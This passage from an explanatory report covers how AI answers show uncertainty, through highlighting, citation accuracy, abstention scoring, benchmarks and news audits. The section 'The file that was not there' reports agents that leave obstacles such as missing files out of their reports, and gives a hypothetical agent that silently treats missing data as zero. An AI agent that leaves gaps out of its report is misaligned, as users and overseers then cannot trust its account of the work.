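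Since both displays used the same scoring program, better presentation must account for some of the improvement. But Mei and colleagues made U-Lens mark smaller pieces of text, rank them, and explain each one, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered most. The comparison also had no version without marks, so it does not show how much either display helped.

Readers also raised the problem that a short list of doubtful items can discourage people from reading the rest. Six participants worried about reading in fragments or losing sight of the whole answer. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Others did extra work to make sure U-Lens had not missed anything. The counts of wasted checks do not show whether this fear is justified, because they cover only the items that people chose to check. To find out, researchers would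 need to count the errors left in the answer when it reached the teammate.

### Google's green and orange highlights

Google based the marks in its Gemini chatbot on a different kind of evidence. When a user pressed the "Double-check response" button, Google compared statements in the answer with web pages. According to an older Google help page, green meant Google Search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, and orange meant it had found content likely to be different. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a library of design examples, describes the feature as an automated check that showed its steps on screen as it ran.

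Searching the web could reveal a mistake that token probabilities would not, because the model makes it confidently every time. But a mistake that many web pages repeat, such as the one about goldfish, could easily be marked green. Google also warned that Gemini had not necessarily used a linked page to write the answer.

Statements with no colour were harder to interpret, and readers could not assume they were safe. The feature left computer code and some tables uncoloured because it did not check them. Elsewhere, a lack of colour could mean that the search had found nothing useful.

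Google probably withdrew the feature between March 2025 and May 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In March 2025, Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* still recommended double-checking as a way to deal with hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up. By May 2026, Google had dropped double-checking from the title of the help page. The page, now called *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes a Sources button that opens a panel of related links. Google's index of help articles in August 2026 listed none about double-checking, although one section heading still mentioned it. With a panel of related links, readers have to find out for themselves whether any page contradicts the answer, which the orange highlight was meant to show them.

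## Do links to sources show readers where evidence is missing?

Most chatbots that search the web put links in their answers so that readers can check claims against their sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. About 91% of the 2,848 answers had citations, with an average of nine. If links were reliable, they could work like the dots that marked Mungo Park's route on Rennell's map, showing readers which claims rested on evidence. A sentence without a link would then be a visible blank. But many links lead to pages that do not support the claim, and few readers open them.

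### How a link gets next to a claim

A system can attach links while it writes an answer or afterwards. In the first method, the system numbers the passages it has retrieved, and the model writes a number after a claim. The model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number can be wrong. In the second method, the system finishes the answer and then searches for pages that resemble it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a test chatbot this way for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. ChatGPT wrote up to three sentences, and a Google search based on those sentences supplied the links. Such a page may support the answer, but the model did not use it when writing.

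With either method, a claim may have a source that supports it, a source that does not, or no source. Readers can't tell the first two apart without opening the link. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI advice on leases, examines whether a reader can find the cited material, whether it applies to the case, and whether it supports the claim. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give. A link to a real statute doesn't help if the statute covers only shops, or if it applies to the tenant's lease but sets no notice period.

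### How often the links hold up

Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of these summaries that the AI company Oumi ran at the request of the New York Times, using 1,609 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA. The summaries answered 91% of the questions correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. The sources supported 67% of the 4,876 individual claims in the summaries. They supported about two thirds of the claims in summaries with the right answer and about half in those with a wrong answer, so missing support was only a weak sign of error.

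On 158 questions that Oumi could compare, correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, but answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from 52% to 38%. Among correct answers, the unsupported share rose from about 42% to 60%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports this rise as 37% to 56%, but Webb's figures show that those are shares of all answers.

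Oumi's automatic checker received only the passages that Google picked out on each page, along with the page's title and address, so some "unsupported" claims may have had support elsewhere on the page. Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble ordinary searches and contains wrong answers. Wrong answers in the test set could distort the 91% but not the 67%, because checking a claim against its source does not involve SimpleQA's answers.

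Chatbots have a similar problem. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 30% to 46% of claims were supported by the link directly after them. Results for long research reports look better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the linked page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. But it also reports that 3% to 13% of web addresses were made up, and argues that tests of whether links support claims overestimate reliability because they assume the linked pages exist.

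The number of links is a poor guide to quality. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, yet came third in accuracy with 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of answers and was right 85.0% of the time. The number of links may also be unrelated to the question. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked nine chatbots the same 30 questions repeatedly in July 2025. Claude gave exactly ten references every time, which the researchers attributed to a fixed setting.

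In medicine, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which summarise the medical research on a question. Between 94% and 100% of the conclusions contained at least one claim that the review did not support. For three research agents from OpenAI and Perplexity, 55% to 75% of the conclusions contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. The study compared the conclusions with the reviews, not with the pages the systems cited, so these figures do not measure citation accuracy. A claim missing from a review may still be true, but one that contradicts the review is more likely to be an error.

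### Who opens the links?

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reported on the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was none.

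According to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*, Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. The 1% figure leaves out some clicks because Pew counted only the first three links in each summary. Pew also repeated the searches in April to see which produced summaries, and some results may have changed by then.

The next year, the same team published a fuller analysis, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which allowed for differences between people and between kinds of search. For a search of a few keywords, the odds of clicking an ordinary result were still about half as high when a summary appeared, though the gap narrowed for longer searches. The team does not claim that the summaries caused the difference. They note that a phone may show no sources until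 the user taps "Show more". The data are from the same month as Pew's first report, so they cannot show whether habits have changed since.

Readers who don't click on links aren't necessarily careless, since someone looking up an actor's age has little reason to read a second page. Experiments better show what people do when they are supposed to care about accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of chatbots' answers. Ding and colleagues let 303 people ask their test chatbot anything and rate how far they trusted the replies. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they worked through questions with ChatGPT, then gave 308 Americans hard factual questions of a similar kind.

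| Situation | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches (Pew Research Center) | Clicking a link in the summary | 1% of visits |
| Rating trust in answers (Ding and colleagues) | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
| Judging ChatGPT's accuracy (Ouyang and Narechania) | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| Hard questions online (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a source | 26% of answers with links |
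| Questions while thinking aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a source | 64% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, but people seem to check more when they have a task to get right, and much more when a researcher is watching. Individuals also differ widely. In Kim's online experiment, 189 people never clicked on a source, while 45 did so for every answer that had one.

### The effect of links that nobody opens

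Because most links stay closed, much of their influence comes from simply being there. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected votes on a website where two anonymous chatbots answer the same question and the user picks the better answer. In seven weeks they gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. Answers with more citations tended to win. In the statistical model

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + β × d)))

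s is the difference in strength between the two chatbots, d is the difference in their number of citations on a standardised scale, and β came out at 0.209. Between equally strong chatbots, an advantage of one unit in citations would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

For roughly 800 conversations, an automatic system also checked whether each linked page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters rewarded both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, which could mean that voters noticed some of them or that there were too few to tell. The votes show only a correlation, and answers with many links may have been better in other ways. But voters who did not open the links could not tell a supporting page from an irrelevant one, so one would expect the two values to be close.

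*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives firmer evidence. It reports an experiment in which 4,927 people, representative of US adults, saw AI answers on nine public issues, such as inflation and vaccine schedules. On average, adding links made people trust the same text more and made them more willing to share it, and broken or invented links had as much effect as valid ones. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine issues, and it was larger among people without a college degree.

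Li and Aral also tested coloured highlights showing how certain the model was. These lowered trust, even when some of them marked text the model was confident about. A company that wanted only for people to trust its answers would therefore add links, good or bad, and leave out the highlights.

Ding and colleagues found that one citation raised trust as much as five. People trusted answers with invalid links, which were taken from other participants' questions, less than answers with valid links. This differs from Li and Aral's result, perhaps because the address of a link meant for another question often looks wrong as soon as a reader hovers over it. When people checked an invalid link, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, not reliably different from the 7.73 for answers with no links. Trust was generally lower when people checked links, but they may have checked because they were already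 suspicious.

### When people do check

Kim and colleagues tested whether links improve decisions as well as trust. Each participant answered eight questions with the help of a fictional AI model that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong, so opening one could expose the mistake.

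| | Neither | Explanation only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | 5.2 points | 3.0 points |

The differences were negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Links alone raised the difference by about 16 points. Unlike the shaded words in the medical experiment, they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

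The improvement was modest, and people with links still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not click and 19.5% for people without links. People chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might not help readers and could harm them by making an answer look more trustworthy. Their experiment tested good links, and Oumi's figures suggest that many real links are worse.

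Readers may check claims better if they can see the evidence without leaving the answer. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim about data. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did with no explanation. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested links that unfold in stages, from a claim to an excerpt and then to the sources the excerpt cites. Participants revised AI-written claims much better with these links than with a tool for chatting about papers, with similar effort.

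### A sentence with no link

No published study appears to have measured whether readers notice when one sentence in an answer lacks a link and the others have them. The nearest evidence comes from Kim's experiment, where 29 people said they had rejected answers that came without sources. One called the lack of links "a red flag". But those answers had no links at all, and the difference was obvious because the same people had seen other answers with three. A single missing link halfway down a paragraph is much easier to overlook, as the missing causes were for the students given the cut fault trees.

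Noticing that links were missing did not seem to protect people either. They accepted 78.2% of wrong answers that had neither links nor an explanation, a higher share than when there were links. Readers may become suspicious when a link is missing, but they have nothing to check. One participant explained, "Without being able to verify info, my gut was my best answer."

An unlinked sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean any of the following:

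- another link in the answer supports the sentence;
- the system found a supporting page but did not link to it;
- the sentence needs no source, because it is common knowledge or just introduces the next point;
- the model wrote it from its training, where it may have had plenty of support or almost none.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found many claims of the first two kinds, and others that no page in the search results supported. To measure missing citations, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) first had to test whether each sentence needed one. Readers would have to make the same judgment, but *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) found that models were less likely than people to choose sentences containing numbers or people's names for citation. A number without a citation may therefore reflect how the model chooses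 what to cite rather than a lack of evidence.

Developers could remove the ambiguity by allowing no unlinked claims. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* tried adding a rule to one research system's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". But if a model obeyed such a rule, it would leave out claims without a source, and readers could not see that anything was missing.

Another option is to mark missing support explicitly. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, a tool that splits an answer and its source papers into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims lack support and which of the papers' claims it left out. Twenty-six researchers used both PaperTrail and an ordinary display with source citations to edit AI-written text about scientific papers. They trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail, but they did not change its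 text significantly more. The authors attribute this to time pressure and the mental effort of checking, and some participants found PaperTrail cluttered. The amount of editing is a crude measure, though, since correcting a serious error may take only one word.

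## When should a system say that it does not know?

A system that finds no support for a claim can leave the claim out, as long as it tells the reader. Declining to answer all or part of a question because there is too little support for an answer is called abstention. Many current models guess at questions they should decline. But needless refusals are a problem too, and the right balance depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and where else the person could look.

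### Four ways to decline

Suppose someone asks who designed a footbridge and when it opened, and the system has thin support for the year.

| Form | Possible reply | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Full abstention | "I don't know." | Nobody is likely to know |
| Partial answer that names its gap | "Ellen Marsh designed it, but I have no reliable date for the opening." | The system has good support for part of the answer |
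| Request for more information | "Two footbridges have that name. Which town do you mean?" | The question leaves something out |
| Referral | "The county archive keeps the council's building records." | Somebody else has the answer |

A bare "I don't know" is rarely the most useful reply, because it gives the person no information to use. A system can combine a partial answer with an admission and a pointer to a source. If asked who designed something and in what year, for example, it could name the designer, say that it doesn't know the year, and mention an archive that might have it. A partial answer must say what is missing, because a reply that gave only the designer would hide the fact that the system doesn't know the year.

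### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know". They developed the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*. The argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

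Even if that text contained no errors, the model would still make some. To show this, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a sorter that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test the sorter on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

share of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × share the sorter gets wrong − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures one kind of poor calibration, which should be small after this stage. Suppose the training text never mentions someone's birthday, and the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. The sorter's cut-off is 1/E, or 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half of the mix. The formula gives 2 × ½ − 1/364, so the model must be wrong at least 99.7% of the time when it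 names a date.

Models also tend to make errors about facts that appear only once in their training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because they appear many times in the training text.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth might give partial credit.

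Ranking models by accuracy alone can put the less reliable one first. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, yet Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer scores 1, abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

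p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80%, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 gives a loss of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a loss of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the loss for 0.75 as 2.)

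*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested the effect of the scoring on four models, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With a simple check added, each model answered twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The published scores with no loss and with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer are enough to calculate how often each model was right, was wrong or declined when the question did not mention scoring.

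| Model | Right / wrong / declined | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check lowered GPT-5's share of right answers by 7 points and its share of wrong answers by 30. Most people would accept that trade, but a company that looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

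When the question stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The improvement at a penalty of zero is weak evidence about abstention, because there the model was instructed always to answer, so it used the check to pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

Telling the models how they would be scored helped some of them even without the check. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

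### Does the argument hold?

Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores on most tests, but they do not measure how much of models' guessing the tests cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out another possible cause, which is that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones. New scoring rules for public tests might therefore not be enough. Developers can also penalise wrong answers in their own training, whatever the public tests reward. Kalai and colleagues would reply that a model that more often declines to answer scores lower on the tests that customers compare. This is a real deterrent to penalising wrong answers, but it does not excuse developers for failing to do so.

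The rule also works only if a model's confidence is roughly right. If a model is 80% confident on questions it gets right 40% of the time, it will answer at t = 0.75 because its expected score is 0.2 points per question, but it will lose 1.4 points per question on average. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the argument, says hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. But this does not prevent errors that a model is confident about, such as the goldfish myth when a model repeats it ten times out of ten.

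Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model might therefore learn to be careful when a test states a penalty for wrong answers, but keep guessing when a parent asks about a dose. Kalai and colleagues also concede that three marks are too few. The rule has no separate mark for a useful partial answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of an invented "30 September".

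These are good reasons not to expect too much from the rule, but they give less support for keeping the usual scoring. That scoring amounts to a threshold of zero, which suits only cases where a wrong answer does no harm.

### How often do models decline?

A model should always decline to answer a question that has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is concentrated.

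*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it is not. If so, they need training in what to write more than they need better ways to detect unsolvable problems. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier.

More recent scores come from questions that do have answers, but hard ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to models that could not search the web. The instructions told the models to answer only if they were confident. Jackson and colleagues, who work at the testing company Artificial Analysis, calculate

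net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

This is the rule above with a loss of 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. No model got more than 39% of the questions right, yet all but one attempted at least 65%. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. That is a weakness of the score, but it also reflects the fact that the other 33 models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

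Scores rose quickly in 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Anthropic's improvement came from answering more questions correctly, not from declining more often. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and, by the formula, about 31% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 67% right and about 24% wrong. When the older model didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about half the time, while the newer one did so nearly three quarters of the time. This may be partly because the questions a better model misses are harder, but models should also be more willing to decline harder questions.

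In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The leading systems in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scored well in two very different ways. The table gives published figures and others derived from the definitions, rounded to whole numbers.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
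| Score if a wrong answer loses nothing | 59 | 68 |
| Score if it loses 1 (the published net score) | 54 | 46 |
| Score if it loses 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. If each model had declined only the questions it would have got wrong, Fable 5.1 would have declined 32% and Gemini 4 Carbon about 41%. Fable 5.1 declined far too few questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon declined close to the right number. Some of the questions Gemini 4 Carbon declined may have been ones it would have got right, but these can't be identified from the scores.

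Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) listed rates in June from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A low rate is not enough to recommend a model. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably did not know most of the answers and declined to answer nearly all of those questions.

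Some mainstream scores now reward abstention, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucinations 5%. A separate index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for abstaining, and Artificial Analysis added an option to decline. But accuracy still gets more attention. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, highlights GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which is second only to Claude Fable 5.2's, but a high accuracy rank does not show how often a model declines to answer.

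### Chatbots and the news

News is hard for chatbots because the facts change daily and false reports can outnumber true ones. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly audits leading chatbots by asking them about false claims in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared two of these audits. The last row of the table shows replies that debunked the claim, calculated as the remainder after the two published rows.

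| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which led chatbots to answer from unreliable pages where they had previously declined. The headline is accurate, but the debunking rate also rose by 14 points. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly reports that the changes made chatbots more useful for some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation.

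Whether the chatbots improved depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. NewsGuard's monthly "fail rate", which counts refusals and false claims equally, fell from 49% to 35%, an improvement. But if a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a false claim loses 1, the chatbots' score per 100 answers fell from 33 to 30. If a false claim loses 3 points, the score fell from −3 to −40. The larger penalty seems more reasonable for false claims about a war or an election.

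The doubling in false claims is less certain than the fall in refusals, because the rate of false claims jumps from month to month. NewsGuard (2025) reported that in June 2025 chatbots made false claims in 28% of replies and gave no answer in 11.5%. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) recorded false claims in 20% of replies in July, and the rate then rose to 35% in August. Refusals fell steadily, to 5% in July and none in August.

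The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used more ordinary questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier round by the BBC alone. Journalists judged 2,709 of the answers and found a significant problem in 45%.

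The 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems are a better guide to how often the assistants should have abstained in some form than the 45% with a significant problem of any kind. The most common problem was with sources, in 31% of answers, and a better link would have fixed many of those. Even when accuracy was the problem, refusing to answer at all would often have been wrong. For example, 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing. A good reply would have given the latest official count with its date and added that the number was still changing. EBU's guide for developers lists both refusing a legitimate news question and using an over-confident tone as errors.

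Both audits used models that companies have since replaced. The 2026 test of chatbots as news intermediaries suggests that accuracy has improved, although the tests are not directly comparable. An accuracy figure does not show whether chatbots have started declining to answer questions again.

### The file that was not there

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, such as opening files and running programs, and then reports what it did. Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, and the March file is missing. If the agent adds up the other eleven and reports "Total sales: £412,000", it has treated March as zero without telling anyone. The person sees a total and has no reason to suspect that a file is missing.

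OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, more often failed in two tests to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that added instructions substantially reduced these omissions.

Instructions help, which is encouraging because it suggests that the models often have the information but leave it out of the report. But a developer who uses the models without such instructions may get more unreported gaps than before. Such an omission is probably more dangerous than a wrong answer in a chat, because the person may have handed over the task to avoid checking each step, and later steps build on the faulty total.

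Agents can also ask about missing information before they make assumptions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as filling in routine details from context but asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. While it waits, it can continue with work that does not depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for the user on consequential decisions. This division is sensible, though the description comes from a product announcement, not a test. The agent should also list its assumptions in the final report so that the user knows which parts of the work depend on them.

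### What people do without an answer

There is much less evidence on how people respond to refusals than on how they respond to hedges. The benchmarks have no users, and NewsGuard and the EBU asked the questions themselves, so none of these tests observed what users do after a system refuses to answer.

The evidence on satisfaction is indirect. The raters' preference for confident answers suggests that people like refusals less than guesses, at least until they learn that a guess was wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, first-person hedges made people less willing to rely on the system. Refusals might reduce that willingness further, or well-judged refusals might raise trust in the answers the system does give.

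The same experiment offers a rough guide to whether people do better with silence than with an answer. The group without AI answers was in much the same position as if the system had declined every question. On the questions that the AI got wrong, this group's share of correct answers was 31.7 percentage points higher than that of people who saw unhedged answers. On the questions that the AI got right, the overall results imply that it was about 11.1 points lower. If an answer has a chance q of being right, silence is better when

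31.7 × (1 − q) > 11.1 × q

which is true when q is below about 0.74. The estimate is crude, because people who never had an AI answer may behave differently from people who asked for one and met a refusal. They also had a good alternative, since they could search the web. Steyvers and colleagues' participants could not, and when they rejected a model's answer, their own choice was right less often than the model's. For people in that position, even a poor answer may be better than none.

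When a chatbot says "I don't know," the user can ask another one that guesses. This could undo much of the benefit of declining, because the first company loses a user without preventing an error. Referring the user to a good source might make switching less common. To test this, researchers could let people use a system for several weeks, vary how it declines, and record where they go next and whether they come back. They would also need to check whether people become less careful with the answers the system does give because they assume it would have declined if it were unsure.

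### Setting the threshold

Kalai and colleagues' rule leaves open how large the loss should be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the case, since an invented acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for a lift. Let B be how much better off a right answer leaves the person than abstention would, and H how much worse off a wrong answer leaves them. Answering is worthwhile when

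p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + B)

If a wrong date in a pub quiz does half as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer when it is more than 33% confident. If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%.

The threshold for answering the same question about a dose can differ from person to person. If the person already has a pharmacist on the phone, the system's answer saves only a few minutes, so B might drop to a quarter of its former value, which would raise the threshold to 97%. If the nearest pharmacy is closed until morning and the person needs the drug tonight, B might be six times as large, which would lower the threshold to 60%. Needless refusals do the most harm to people who have nowhere else to ask, and a chatbot usually cannot identify them without a follow-up question.

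Some of the harm falls on people outside the conversation. In BBC research that EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. If a company set its threshold by user satisfaction alone, it would leave that harm out of H, and its system would answer too often.

The threshold applies to each claim separately, so a system can usually answer part of a question and decline the rest. When a parent asks about a medicine, the system might be 99% sure what the drug treats and 70% sure of the dose for a child. With a threshold of 90%, it should explain what the drug treats, say that it has no reliable dose for a child, and refer the parent to a pharmacist.

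## What can written answers borrow from maps?

An AI system that explains what a medicine treats but declines to give a child's dose leaves a gap in its answer that it has to label. Map-makers' ways of showing gaps have rough equivalents in prose, but researchers have tested some of these equivalents on readers far more than others.

| On a map | In a written answer | Tests with readers |
|---|---|---|
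| A labelled blank, such as d'Anville's note about unknown lands | A named gap: "I have no reliable date for the opening" | No direct test in the studies of hedges, marks and links |
| Blur | Less precise wording: "in the 1880s" instead of "1887" | Only of hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", which leave the date as precise as before |
| Texture, such as hatching | A mark on a sentence, phrase or number | Several, with mixed results |
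| A source code for each cell, as in GEBCO's second grid | A link after each claim | Several; good links helped somewhat, but most people did not open them |
| A source diagram | A coverage statement, giving what the system searched and what it did not find | A related test of notes on an answer's limitations |

Less precise wording changes the claim itself, which a hedge does not. If a bridge opened in 1885, "I'm not sure, but it opened in 1887" is wrong and "It opened in the 1880s" is right. The closest map technique is a palette that merges colours as certainty falls. But a reader who sees "in the 1880s" cannot tell whether the system lacks the exact year or left it out as unnecessary, so the system should add that it does not know the exact year.

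*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024) tested notes on limitations, with results that seem discouraging at first. In the study, 160 crowd workers each rated ten answers of up to three sentences. Most saw the answers with a source passage, a confidence rating and, in many cases, a note on limitations. Those who saw none of these additions gave the highest ratings for usefulness.

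Some groups saw limitation notes that were deliberately irrelevant, such as a warning about an outdated source when the real problem was a controversial topic. The researchers made the mismatch easy to spot, but it did not reliably affect how much people felt the assistant had helped them see the answers' limitations. Completeness ratings were also not reliably lower for the flawed answers, although some of those answers covered only one aspect of the question.

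Łajewska and colleagues suggest that the additions might have made people more critical, so a lower usefulness rating may be a good sign. The study did not measure whether people made better decisions. It also left out cases where the system found no answer, which is when telling readers what is missing matters most.

### One question, four answers

In this invented example, a mother asks whether she can take Norvexil, a fictitious drug, for hay fever while breastfeeding. The system has found a reliable leaflet on the drug's use and side effects, but the leaflet does not mention breastfeeding.

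| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | Yes, you can take Norvexil while breastfeeding. One tablet relieves hay fever for about 24 hours and may make you drowsy. Very little of the drug passes into breast milk, so it will not affect your baby. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but it seems you can take Norvexil while breastfeeding. One tablet relieves hay fever for about 24 hours and may make you drowsy. Very little of the drug passes into breast milk, so it will not affect your baby. |
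| Marked by sentence (italics stand for shading that means "little support") | *Yes, you can take Norvexil while breastfeeding.* One tablet relieves hay fever for about 24 hours and may make you drowsy. *Very little of the drug passes into breast milk, so it will not affect your baby.* |
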